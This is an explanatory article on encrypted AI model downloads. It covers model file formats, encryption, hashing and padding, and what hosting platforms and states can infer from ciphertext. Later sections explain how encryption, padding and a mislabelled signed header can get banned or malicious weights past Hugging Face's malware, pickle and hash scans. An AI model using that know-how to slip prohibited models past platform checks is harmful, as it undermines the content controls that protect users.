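# Encrypted AI model downloads: what platforms and states can and cannot find out about their content

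## What is a model file, and who can examine it on its way to a user?

An encrypted AI model download is the transfer of a trained AI model as a file that only someone with the right secret key can read. Apart from its size, a model file is an ordinary file. People upload it to hosting sites, send it across networks and keep copies on their own disks, and they can encrypt it at any of these stages. How much a hosting company, a network operator or a government can then learn about the file depends mostly on when it was encrypted and who has the key.

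### Weights and the files that hold them

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which encode what the model has learned, as the legal scholar Sharma explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). To answer a question, a computer loads the weights into memory and combines them arithmetically with the text of the question, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and only let customers send questions in. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights as a file, which, as Sharma notes, users can copy, run on private machines and keep forever.

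Published models usually reach users through a hosting platform. The best known, Hugging Face, held about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). A model's folder on such a platform often contains configuration files as well as weights. If the model has an unusual design, the folder also contains program code for applying the weights. Siddiq and colleagues point out that without this code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand.

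Three file formats are common. A safetensors file has a short readable header that lists every block of numbers in the model, followed by the numbers themselves, called weights. A pickle-based file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and those instructions can include any program code. A GGUF file contains the weights, a description of the model and its vocabulary data, so a single file is enough to run the model on a home computer.

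According to Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation, the first 8 bytes of a safetensors file hold the length of the header. The header is plain text and lists each block of data (a "tensor") with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw data. An entry with the type F16 and the dimensions 1 × 16 × 256 denotes 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes. Pickle, an older format, is risky because loading a file can run a program that someone has put inside it. Safetensors has become the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face's site, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

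The size of a model file follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 7.3 billion parameters needs 14.6 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, the usual precision for published weights, according to *Concept Deep Dive*, a guide from the French model developer Mistral AI. It needs 7.3 gigabytes at 1 byte per parameter and 3.65 at half a byte. Storing the same weights at lower precision is called quantisation. Mistral AI says most models lose little quality until the precision drops below 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter.

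A model with 7.5 billion parameters at 2 bytes each has 15 billion bytes of weights. The safetensors format caps the header at 100 megabytes, which would be under 1 per cent of this file, and real headers are normally far smaller. Some software will display the size as 15 GB and some as about 14 GiB, because a GB is 10⁹ bytes and a GiB is 2³⁰ (Raschka, *LLM Memory Calculator*). File size alone does not determine the number of parameters, since 15 billion bytes could equally hold 15 billion parameters at 1 byte each, or 30 billion at half a byte.

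### Encryption, keys and hashes

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with a particular piece of information, the key, can unscramble it. The readable data is called plaintext and the scrambled version ciphertext. *Key Concepts in Encryption*, a guide from the US digital-rights organisation Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), uses Julius Caesar's cipher as its first example. This cipher replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, so the rule is "shift the letters" and the key is the number three. Modern ciphers such as AES, the standard choice for encrypting files, apply many rounds of scrambling. Their rules are public, so secrecy depends entirely on the key, which is far too long to guess.

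AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a file, so the sender has to get that key to the recipient. Public-key encryption solves this problem. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a matching private key, the only one that can decrypt. Because public-key encryption is slow and best suited to small messages, senders often combine it with AES. To send the 15-billion-byte model, a sender would encrypt the file with AES and then use the recipient's public key to encrypt the AES key, which is only a few dozen bytes long.

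A hash is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. The *hash function* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, compares it to a fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function returns 32 bytes whether the input is an email or the 15-billion-byte model. Computing a hash takes no key, and there is no practical way to work back from the hash to the file or to find two different files with the same hash. Two people who each hold a copy can therefore compare hashes to find out whether the copies are identical, but the comparison can't tell them anything else. Changing one bit of a file changes its hash completely, so a quantised version of a model and an encrypted copy each have their own hash, unrelated to the original's.

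### Three ways to send the file

If the file is not encrypted at any stage, every machine that passes it along can read it and keep a copy. Unencrypted transfers have become unusual on the web. EFF's *What Should I Know About Encryption?* notes that encrypted connections are now so common that many browsers have stopped displaying the "https" in front of an address.

An ordinary download today uses transport encryption, known by the name of its protocol, TLS. The user's device and the platform's server agree on a key when they connect, and encrypt everything that passes between them. The server has that key too. When a developer uploads a model, the server decrypts what arrives and stores a file it can read, and when a user asks for the model, the server encrypts it afresh for that user's connection. A network operator in between, such as the user's internet provider, can see which site the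 user has contacted, when, and roughly how much data has moved. It cannot see which page or file the user asked for. (A virtual private network, or VPN, hides even the site from the internet provider, but the VPN company then occupies the same position.)

According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the company runs every uploaded file through an antivirus program and lists the outside functions that each pickle file would call on loading. It can do this only because it holds the files in plaintext. A platform may also encrypt its own disks, which protects the files if someone steals a disk, but the platform keeps the key and can still read every file.

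When a model is public, anyone, including an official, can download the same file from its page, so its content is not secret. TLS still hides from anyone monitoring the network which file a particular user fetched.

If the sender encrypts the file before uploading it, the platform's server has only ciphertext, even after it removes the TLS encryption used for the connection. This is end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the intended recipient can undo. People associate it with messaging apps, but EFF's *Communicating With Others* lists file transfers among its uses, and notes that even an eavesdropper with access to the service itself would see only encrypted data.

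Software for encrypting AI models already exists, and its purpose is mostly commercial. A hospital or law firm that has fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on its own records may want to distribute the result without exposing it. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype file format for such cases. It extends safetensors, encrypting each block of weights with its own key and then encrypting those keys with a master key. The owner can put the file on a public platform and give the master key only to authorised users. The paper also lists existing products that handle encrypted models, including OpenVINO, Windows ML and CoreWeave's Tensorizer. An encrypted model on a hosting site is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone is evading a rule.

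CryptoTensors leaves the header readable so that platforms can index the file and software can load parts of it without decrypting the whole. A platform holding such a file can still see the names and dimensions of all the blocks. A sender who cares more about secrecy than convenience can encrypt the entire file, including the header. The right-hand column of the table describes files that are fully encrypted and whose key has stayed private. If the publisher posts the key publicly, the platform and the state can use it too.

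| | In the clear | TLS only | Encrypted before upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosting platform** | Plaintext | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
| **Network operator** | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| **State** | Plaintext, from the network or the platform | Ciphertext from the network; plaintext from the platform, by legal demand or by downloading a public file | Ciphertext from both; plaintext only from someone who has the key or a decrypted copy |
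| **Recipient's device** | Plaintext | Plaintext | Ciphertext, then plaintext once the user applies the key |

The state has no fixed place on the route, so it gets what the other parties hold by asking, compelling or intercepting. It can therefore learn only what they can. The state and these parties can also collect some metadata, or facts about the transfer other than its content, such as its time, size and destination. Most of this metadata stays visible when the file is encrypted.

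The bottom row always ends in plaintext because, for practical purposes, a computer has to decrypt a model to run it. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on encrypted numbers, but Zhu and colleagues report that running a single input once through a model of about 100 million parameters this way takes several minutes. The 7.5-billion-parameter model is about 75 times that size and would need one such pass for every word or piece of a word it writes.

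### What "what does it contain?" can mean

A platform or an official who asks what a file contains may want to know whether it is an AI model at all, which model it is, or what the model can do. Someone who can read the file can answer some of these questions much more fully than others.

Model files are easy to recognise. Every GGUF file begins with the four letters "GGUF", which the *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* entry in the British National Archives' public register of file formats lists as the identifying mark. A safetensors file has a plain-text header near the start. A program can identify the 15-billion-byte file as a model after reading a tiny part of it, and it could do the same for a CryptoTensors file, whose header anyone can read.

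Identifying the model is harder, because the file's description of it may be false. The GGUF specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, provides fields for a model's name, author, organisation, version and licence, but all are optional, and whoever makes the file can enter a false name. A matching hash is much better evidence, but this check only works if the examiner already has the original's hash and the file is an exact copy. Otherwise, the names and dimensions of the blocks narrow the possibilities to a family of models with the same design. They do not usually distinguish a model from a fine-tuned version of it, because fine-tuning typically changes the numbers but not their arrangement.

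No field in any of these formats reliably shows what a model can do. GGUF has a free-form description field, but the author can write anything in it, and the specification treats the weights as arbitrary binary data. Someone who wants to know whether the 7.5-billion-parameter model can write working malware will generally have to load it and test it.

Which of these questions matters depends on the rule someone wants to enforce. A duty to log all transfers of AI models only requires the platform or operator to recognise that a file is a model. To ban a particular company's models, an enforcer has to identify them, including renamed copies. A limit on dangerous capabilities is the most demanding, because it depends on what the model does when someone runs it.

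Governments have begun to ask who can examine model files because the files now matter to them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the American developer Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first major use of those laws directly against AI models. A month later, Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban on Chinese models nearly impossible to enforce. By November, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials had stopped short of restricting the Chinese developers and were considering whether to make American companies disclose that they use the models.

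## What does an encrypted file reveal to someone without the key?

Suppose a developer encrypts the 15-billion-byte model with AES before uploading it, and an inspector at the hosting platform, who doesn't have the key, wants to know whether the file contains a particular banned model. If the developer encrypted the whole file properly, the inspector can learn little more than its length. Cryptographers define "properly" with a game.

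### The inspector's game

Bellare and Rogaway's *Symmetric Encryption*, a textbook chapter, describes the standard test of whether an encrypted file reveals anything about its content. An inspector chooses two files of the same length, say the banned model and an archive of holiday videos, and gives both to a referee. The referee picks a random key, tosses a coin to choose one of the files, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext. The inspector then has to say which file was encrypted.

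These rules make the inspector's task easier than a real platform's. The inspector knows the full contents of both files and has only two possibilities to consider, while a platform usually has no idea what an uploader might have encrypted.

Anyone can be right half the time by guessing, so the score is how much better the inspector does than that:

advantage = | P("model" when it was the model) − P("model" when it was the archive) |

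Each P is the probability that the inspector answers "model" in that case. Guessing at random or always answering "model" gives an advantage of 0. An inspector who is right 75 per cent of the time in both cases has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A cipher is secure in this sense if no feasible method gives the inspector more than a negligible advantage, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁰.

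Suppose a filter flags 99 per cent of encrypted copies of the banned model and only 1 per cent of encrypted copies of the archive. In the game, the inspector could answer "model" whenever the filter flags the file and "archive" otherwise, for an advantage of 0.98. The filter would therefore be an attack on the cipher, so nobody can build it if the cipher has no feasible attack. This argument makes no assumption about how the filter works, so it also applies to a neural network trained on millions of encrypted models.

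Someone could sell a filter for ciphertext, but it would flag encrypted models and encrypted archives at practically the same rate. If it caught 99 per cent of the models, it would also flag about 99 per cent of the archives.

A cipher that is secure under this game also hides whether the file is a model. If the ciphertext revealed any feature of the plaintext, the inspector could win by submitting one file with that feature and one without it. Bellare and Rogaway want a definition this strict because the designer of a cipher can't know which details matter to its users. In their example, an investor sends a broker a string of bits, each meaning "buy" or "sell" for one stock. An eavesdropper who learned only the first bit would know what the investor was doing with the first stock.

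Homomorphic encryption might look like a way around the argument, since it allows calculation on encrypted numbers. A platform could in principle run a filter on a file encrypted with such a scheme, but the filter's verdict would come out encrypted too, and the platform would need the key to read it. (A sender who has the plaintext can produce a cryptographic proof about it, but the platform can't produce one from the ciphertext.)

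The inspector may have other evidence about the file. If the file name and the uploader's history make the inspector 60 per cent sure that the file is the banned model, studying the ciphertext will not change that figure.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee assumes a sound cipher, correct use and a secret key.

To keep a file secret from someone with unlimited computing power, the key would have to be as long as the data, so the sender of a 15 GB model would also have to deliver a 15 GB key. AES keys are only 16 to 32 bytes long. An inspector could try every key, but even a 16-byte key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the inspector would need a shortcut. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, but experts trust AES because many of them have looked for one and failed.

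In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on a weakened form of AES, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The attack is 200 to 800 times better than the best earlier ones, but it works on 7 rounds of scrambling, while the real cipher with a 16-byte key has 10. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*, even the 7-round attack requires the encryptions of an impractical number of plaintexts chosen by the attacker. An inspector with one uploaded file does not have these encryptions.

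*AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* (Metz) reports that there was no known practical break of RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption, despite rumours in late November 2026 that AI had broken it. According to Metz, Anthropic had found a theoretical weakness in a more specialised method. A practical break of RSA would matter for encrypted models even if AES stayed secure, because senders often use public-key encryption to deliver the AES key. An inspector who had kept both the encrypted file and the encrypted key could then recover the key and open the file.

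Quantum computers pose a similar threat to RSA. But almost all experts agree that 128-bit AES keys are safe against them, according to the cryptography engineer Valsorda. The best-known quantum method would need roughly 2⁶⁴ steps to find such a key, and running them one after another would take far too long.

Even a sound cipher can fail if the software applies it badly. AES encrypts only 16 bytes at a time, so a program has to apply it repeatedly to encrypt a long file. The most obvious method, electronic codebook mode (ECB), encrypts each group of 16 bytes separately with the same key, so identical groups of plaintext become identical groups of ciphertext. An inspector who submits a file of zeros and an equally long file with no repeated groups can tell which one was encrypted by checking whether the ciphertext repeats.

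*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) showed that encryption does little to protect a model on a device that can decrypt it. The researchers collected 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. Of these, 59 per cent had some protection for the model. The researchers ran the apps and copied the decrypted models out of memory, obtaining 18 different models that 347 apps used between them. A hosting platform that only stores an encrypted file can't do this, because the file is never decrypted there.

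### Why hash matching fails

A platform can block a known plaintext file by comparing its hash with a list of known hashes. This fails once the file is encrypted, because the encrypted copy has a different hash from the original, and encrypting the same file under two different keys produces ciphertexts with unrelated hashes.

Even reusing the key does not normally help the inspector. In counter mode, a common way of applying AES to long files, the program first picks a random 16-byte starting value, R. It then encrypts R + 1, R + 2, R + 3 and so on, 937,500,000 values in all for the 15-billion-byte model, to produce a long stream of random-looking bits. The program compares this stream with the file bit by bit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. It puts R at the front of the ciphertext so that the recipient, who has the key, can generate the same stream and recover the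 file. If someone encrypts the file again with the same key, the program picks a new R, and the whole ciphertext changes.

Bellare and Rogaway explain that a secure cipher has to vary its output in some such way. If the same file and key always gave the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could tell when someone sent the same message twice. In a fuller version of the game, the inspector can request several encryptions under one key. The inspector could then win against a cipher with fixed output by requesting an encryption of the banned model and comparing its hash with that of the test file.

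The platform can't get round this by listing the hashes of every possible encrypted copy either, because a 16-byte key and a 16-byte starting value give 2²⁵⁶ combinations for each model.

Hashes still identify exact copies of a ciphertext. If someone leaks the key to an encrypted upload and the platform finds a banned model inside, it can add the ciphertext's hash to its list and remove every identical copy. The uploader can easily get around this by encrypting the model again, which produces a file with a new hash. Two accounts that hold the same ciphertext very probably got it from the same source, but the platform can't learn the contents from the match.

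A program can undo all of this by mistakenly using the same key and the same R for two files, because it then combines both with the same stream. Comparing the two ciphertexts bit by bit cancels out the stream and shows where the plaintexts differ, so an inspector who has one of the files unencrypted can work out the other. CryptoTensors, an encrypted model format by Zhu and colleagues, guards against such reuse by generating a new random key and a new starting value for every block of weights.

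### Can a test for randomness pick out models?

Ordinary model weights do look different from ciphertext. The usual measure is entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable a value is:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the data that has the value x. If all 256 possible byte values are equally common, the entropy is 8 bits per byte, the maximum. Standard ciphers are designed to produce output that no feasible test can tell from random bits, so ciphertext has an entropy very close to 8 and compression programs can't shorten it.

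Most published models store each weight as a 16-bit number in a format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, 8 bits (the exponent) give the rough size as a power of two, and 7 bits give the exact value within that range. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of each part in several language models. The sign and the 7 finer bits were almost completely unpredictable, but the exponent had only about 2.6 bits of entropy out of 8. Each weight therefore holds about 10.6 bits of information (1 + 7 + 2.6), so a good compression program can shrink the weights to about two thirds of their size without losing anything.

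Unencrypted model files can be compressed because trained weights are nearly all small numbers of similar magnitude. *ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and that 12 of them account for almost 99.9 per cent of weights. The general-purpose compression program Zstd reduced a Llama 3.1 model to 77.7 per cent of its size, and the paper's own program, designed for model files, reduced it to 66.4 per cent. At these rates the 15 GB model would shrink to about 11.7 GB or 10 GB, while an encrypted copy would stay at 15 GB.

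Newer models have the same property. In a 2026 analysis of compressed weights, *ZipServ* reports exponent entropies between 2.57 and 2.74 bits for three of them. However, other kinds of data can show the same pattern. *LCT* (2026) gives an entropy of 10.46 bits out of 16 for random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve and stored as BF16. A file of scientific measurements could compress just as well as a model.

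If a 15 GB file shrinks by a quarter when compressed, the inspector knows that most of it isn't ciphertext and may suspect that it contains 16-bit weights. A file that doesn't shrink could be ciphertext, but videos and zip archives hardly shrink either, because they are already compressed. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) points out that even Microsoft Word documents cause false alarms in entropy tests, since a DOCX file is a zip archive.

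Some unencrypted models also fail to shrink when compressed, because quantisation packs more information into each bit. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that models quantised with two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, still compressed to between 85 and 91 per cent of their original size, but some GGUF models did not compress at all. Apart from its readable header, such a file could be mistaken for ciphertext in a simple compression test.

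More elaborate tests can often separate encrypted data from compressed data. The classifier in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021) was right 86 per cent of the time on 512-byte fragments, and up to 100 per cent of the time on 8-kilobyte fragments of formats such as PDF, JPEG and MP3. This is compatible with the game, in which both possible answers are encrypted files. A classifier can detect that compressed data is slightly less random than ciphertext, but the ciphertext gives it no information about which plaintext was encrypted.

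Sun and colleagues identified encrypted models by combining an entropy test with other clues. They treated a file as encrypted if its entropy was at least about 7.99 bits per byte, whereas unencrypted model files in one app store typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. To decide whether an encrypted file was a model, they looked at its name, folder and size, and checked whether the app contained AI software. A platform that receives a single encrypted file called "backup.bin" has few of these clues. It can conclude from the entropy test alone that the file looks random, but not that it is a model.

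### Headers that stay readable

The security guarantee covers only the encrypted parts of a file, and many formats leave a header unencrypted. A file encrypted with PGP, a long-established standard for email and files, normally reveals the encryption method and the intended recipients' public keys, according to *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018). If a recipient has published their public key under their own name, the header effectively identifies them.

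A CryptoTensors file reveals more. Besides the names and dimensions of the blocks of weights, it can include a key identifier, the address of a server that supplies keys, and certificates, according to Zhu and colleagues. The publisher also signs the header digitally. An inspector may therefore be able to establish who published the encrypted model. The signature is better evidence than the optional author field of an ordinary GGUF file, because an impostor can't sign with someone else's private key. The format also lets publishers encrypt only some blocks and leave the rest readable by anyone.

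These headers are convenient, but a sender can leave them out. Nikitin and colleagues designed a file format called a Padded Uniform Random Blob, or PURB, in which every byte looks random to outsiders. The recipient still needs to find out how to decrypt the file, so a PURB begins with a one-time public key from the sender, disguised as random bits. The recipient combines it with their own private key to compute a secret, which they use to work out where in the file to look for a short encrypted segment containing the key to everything else. If the segment isn't there, the recipient tries the next place in a fixed pattern. Creating a PURB for one recipient took 8 milliseconds on a laptop.

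An outsider can't prove that a PURB is an encrypted file or tell which program produced it. But few people have a reason to store 15 GB of random bytes, so an inspector would presumably guess that the file was encrypted.

### Length and padding

Both files in the game have the same length because ordinary encryption does not hide length. Counter mode adds only a 16-byte starting value, so the inspector can subtract 16 bytes from the encrypted file's size to get the exact size of the plaintext.

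A file's exact size can be distinctive. Nikitin and colleagues found that 83 per cent of 56,517 software packages for the Ubuntu operating system had a size that no other package shared. Anyone with a list of the packages and their sizes could identify one of these files from its length alone, however strong the encryption. The share with a unique size was 87 per cent for 191,250 YouTube videos and 68 per cent for a sample of popular websites.

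Nikitin and colleagues did not test AI models, and their result probably applies to them only in part. A platform could easily list the exact sizes of all its public models. But a fine-tuned model may be the same length as the original or differ by only a few bytes in the header, so a matching size would often identify only a family of models. The list would be useless for identifying private models.

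Senders can blur the length by padding, which means adding meaningless data before encryption. Rounding up to a multiple of 512 bytes is cheap for large files but left most of the sizes in the study as distinctive as before. Rounding up to the next power of two hides far more, but it can almost double the file. Nikitin and colleagues propose a compromise called Padmé, which rounds by an amount that grows with the file. For a file of L bytes:

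E = ⌊log₂ L⌋

S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1

padded length = L rounded up to a multiple of 2^(E − S)

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The 15,000,000,000-byte model lies between 2³³ and 2³⁴, so E is 33. The logarithm of 33 is just over 5, so S is 6. The sender therefore rounds up to a multiple of 2²⁷, or 134,217,728 bytes. The next multiple is the 112th, which is 15,032,385,536 bytes. Padding adds about 32 million bytes, or 0.2 per cent. (This leaves out the few bytes that encryption itself adds.)

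The table compares the methods on this file and on the Ubuntu packages.

| Padding | Length of the 15,000,000,000-byte model | Ubuntu packages with a unique size | Average increase for Ubuntu packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000,000,000 | 83% | 0% |
| Multiple of 512 bytes | 15,000,000,000 (already a multiple) | Nearly as many | 14.1% |
| Padmé | 15,032,385,536 | 3% | 3.1% |
| Next power of two | 17,179,869,184 | None | 43.2% |

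Padmé never adds more than 12 per cent to a file's size. The worst case is a 9-byte file, which it rounds up to 10 bytes. For files about as large as the example, the limit is under 1.6 per cent. The share of unique sizes fell to 3 per cent for the YouTube videos as well, and to 6 per cent for the websites.

Counting the possible lengths is one way to measure how much an encrypted file's length reveals. An unpadded file of up to 2⁴⁰ bytes (about 1.1 terabytes) can have any of about a trillion lengths, and specifying one takes 40 bits. Padding with Padmé reduces the possible lengths to about 1,200, which takes 11 bits, and padding to a power of two reduces them to 41, which takes 6 bits.

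For a model, those 11 bits can still be informative. Every file between 14,898,167,809 and 15,032,385,536 bytes is padded to the same length as the example. If the inspector has other reason to think the file contains a model with 2 bytes per weight, the length implies between 7.45 and 7.52 billion parameters. That would rule out most models, though not necessarily the banned one.

A sender could also add a random amount of padding. Nikitin and colleagues exclude this option partly because an observer who sees many transmissions of the same file can average out the randomness. This objection is weaker for someone who uploads a model once than on a network, where an operator may see thousands of downloads and can also time them.

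Compressing the model before encrypting it changes the file's length, but the new length depends on the contents and can help identify them. If the referee in the game compressed files first, the 15 GB model would shrink to about 10 GB while the equally long video archive stayed close to 15 GB, so the inspector could easily tell them apart by length. An inspector with a copy of the banned model could also compress it with the same program and compare the lengths. To prevent this, the sender would have to pad the file after compressing it.

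## What can a hosting platform check, and which checks survive encryption?

A hosting platform rarely has to inspect files it cannot read. Most uploads to Hugging Face are readable, and the company designed its checks for readable files. It has to automate those checks, since the site gains thousands of models a day and Siddiq and colleagues consider manual review impractical at that rate. According to *Unmoderated by Design*, a report by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the watchdog group AI Forensics, the site had more than 2.9 million models by July 2026.

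Nearly all of the automated checks scan for harmful code or data, such as a virus or a leaked password, and none tests what the model can do. A model trained to write malware could pass every scan described here if it were uploaded as a safetensors file, because the file contains only numbers and a list of their positions.

### What happens to an upload

Whenever a user adds or changes files, Hugging Face scans them with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that looks for the signatures of known malware. If ClamAV finds something, the site marks the file as infected, warns visitors and advises the owner to delete it, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The file stays up until somebody removes it. A file with no label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

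ClamAV used to miss malicious pickle files. In August 2025 Cisco announced that it would scan every public file on Hugging Face with an updated ClamAV engine that has methods designed to detect them. How well this works on very large files is unclear. In a forum question titled *ClamAV*, a user wrote that the program could not handle files over 2 GB and asked how Hugging Face got around this. Hugging Face says that it scans every file and mentions no size limit.

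In a separate scan, Hugging Face reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the outside functions the file would import, and highlights any suspicious ones next to the file. A model needs functions that rebuild tables of numbers but has no obvious need for `exec`, which runs any text as a Python program, so that import would stand out. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

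Code in a model file is often harmless, so a list of imports produces false alarms. Hugging Face therefore also shows results from the security company JFrog, whose scanner analyses the code and tries to determine whether it is malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says the scanner first identifies a file's type from its opening bytes and extension, and lists nine types, including pickle, PyTorch and GGUF. Safetensors is not among them, presumably because the format has no place for code. JFrog also warns that its scanner flags some models that Hugging Face considers safe, and that Hugging Face flags some that JFrog considers safe. According to Hugging Face, a second outside scanner, Protect AI's Guardian, looks for attacks in pickle files and in Keras, another model format.

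Another scan protects uploaders who accidentally leave passwords or access keys in their files. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, a program called TruffleHog searches for these credentials and tries each one on the service it belongs to, and Hugging Face emails the owner only about those that work. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. Many owners evidently never fix the problem, but some of these credentials may be in old files that the platform has never checked, since Hugging Face runs TruffleHog only on new or modified files.

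The last check is a hash lookup. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects malware reports, announced that its results would appear on Hugging Face's file pages. Hugging Face compares a file's hash with VirusTotal's database without sharing the file's contents, according to its own announcement, *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid, 2025). The lookup is quick even for a 15 GB model, but it can only match a file that VirusTotal already has on record.

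### What the scanners do with ciphertext

Hugging Face's documentation of these scans gives no special rule for encrypted files, so the outcomes in this table follow from how each scanner works. The middle column is for a fully encrypted file, and the right-hand column is for a CryptoTensors file, which has encrypted weights and a readable header.

| Check | Fully encrypted file | CryptoTensors file |
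|---|---|---|
| Malware signatures (ClamAV) | Runs, but has only random-looking bytes to search | Can search the header, but not the weights |
| Pickle imports | Finds no instructions to list | Does not apply, as the format has no instructions |
| Code analysis (JFrog) | Cannot tell the type from the opening bytes | Does not list the safetensors type |
| Leaked passwords (TruffleHog) | Finds nothing in the file | Could find a password left in the header |
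| Hash lookup (VirusTotal) | Matches only an identical ciphertext already on record | The same |

None of the scanners in the table has to flag content it can't read, and there is evidence that the platform has let unreadable files through. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that researchers at the security company ReversingLabs found on the site. The models weren't encrypted, but their makers had packaged them in a way that the pickle scanner couldn't parse. It apparently didn't recognise the files as pickles, two of the scanners reported no problem, and the site displayed no warning.

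A clean scan result for an encrypted file is therefore little evidence that the file is safe. If a fully encrypted pickle contains malicious code, the code will run when the recipient decrypts and loads it. The platform can't scan the decrypted file, but the recipient can do so before loading it, since ClamAV is free and works just as well on a home computer.

When a model's weights are encrypted, the platform can still read the description page, the configuration files and any program code that comes with the weights, unless the uploader also encrypts these or leaves them out.

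### CryptoTensors as a worked case

Zhu and colleagues, at Huawei and two Chinese universities, designed CryptoTensors for organisations, such as hospitals and law firms, that want to distribute a privately fine-tuned model without publishing it. Large companies protect such models with private servers or contracts, but Zhu and colleagues consider both impractical for small teams. Encrypting the file lets a small company use a public platform as cheap storage without having to trust it. If the company started from an open-weight model, it can choose to encrypt only the parts it has changed.

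The file contains its own rules about who may open it. When a user loads the model, the software first looks in the header for a field that marks the file as encrypted. It then fetches the publisher's public signing key and checks the digital signature, which covers the whole header. Next it checks whether the user's machine meets the publisher's conditions, which might require a particular device. If the master key is on a remote server, the software sends the server the header and measurements of the machine. The server checks the signature and applies a second set of conditions before it releases the key. The software can then decrypt each block of weights the first time it needs that block.

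Encryption causes the user little inconvenience. In a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, it added about 99 kilobytes to the file, all in the header. The model took 25.6 seconds to load instead of 4.6, but then produced text at the same speed as without encryption.

The header describes the blocks of weights and also shows a platform that the file is encrypted and what conditions a user must meet to open it. If the platform can get the publisher's signing key, it can confirm that nobody has altered the header since the publisher signed it. If the header gives the address of a key server, the platform or a government also knows whom to ask for the decryption key.

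The platform can't confirm that the description is true. The header contains a short check value for each encrypted block to reveal tampering, but the platform would need that block's key to test it. A publisher could therefore sign a header that describes a harmless translation model and put the banned model's weights in the encrypted blocks. A signature is stronger evidence when it comes from a well-known company with a certificate in its own name, because the company has a reputation to lose. Anyone can generate an anonymous signing key in a moment and abandon it after one upload.

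A platform might not notice that the file is encrypted. The encrypted weights take up exactly the same space as the originals, so ordinary safetensors software can load the file, although the numbers it gets are meaningless. The file would also pass a check that only validates the safetensors format. To detect the encryption, the platform has to look for the extra fields in the header or examine the weights.

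### Refusing what the platform cannot read

The platform could reject any file that its scanners fail to parse. Orchard Core's *Antivirus* describes a similar module for websites, which rejects an upload if the scanner finds malware, and also if the scanner breaks down or takes too long. SONPO's *(v1.6) Encrypted content detection settings* describes a setting that lets the administrator choose whether to block encrypted files or only mark them, and another that treats files too large to check as clean. For a 15 GB model, the size setting could matter more than the encryption setting.

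The rule would mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. It would block the hospital's encrypted model, damaged uploads, and any new format that the scanners don't support yet. A platform that also stores nearly a million datasets would get many false alarms from unusual but harmless files. The rule would also miss CryptoTensors files, because they parse normally.

A stricter check could also test whether the data compresses. If a file's header specifies 16-bit weights but the data won't compress, the platform has good reason to suspect encryption. But some quantised models don't compress either, so the platform would have to either reject them by mistake or exempt them, which could let through encrypted files labelled as quantised models.

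A more moderate rule would require a readable format such as safetensors, which would remove most of the danger from pickle files. PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, has a safe loading mode that accepts little besides weights. *SafePickle* (2026) reports that this mode refuses to load 15 per cent of files on Hugging Face, which gives some indication of the disruption the rule would cause. Owners could probably convert many of these files, but abandoned models would become unavailable. The rule would also leave out the program code that some models need, which Siddiq and colleagues found in around 45,000 repositories across five platforms. As CryptoTensors demonstrates, a readable format guarantees only a readable header.

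If the platform demanded the key, it could decrypt the file and run every scan. It could also tell whether the key was genuine, at least for a CryptoTensors file, because the check values would fail with a wrong one. This is the only option that restores every check encryption blocks, and the hardest to accept for a company that encrypted its model to keep it from the platform. The platform would also have to guard a collection of master keys to valuable models, which would attract thieves. Publishers who objected could move the file to an ordinary storage service and post a link.

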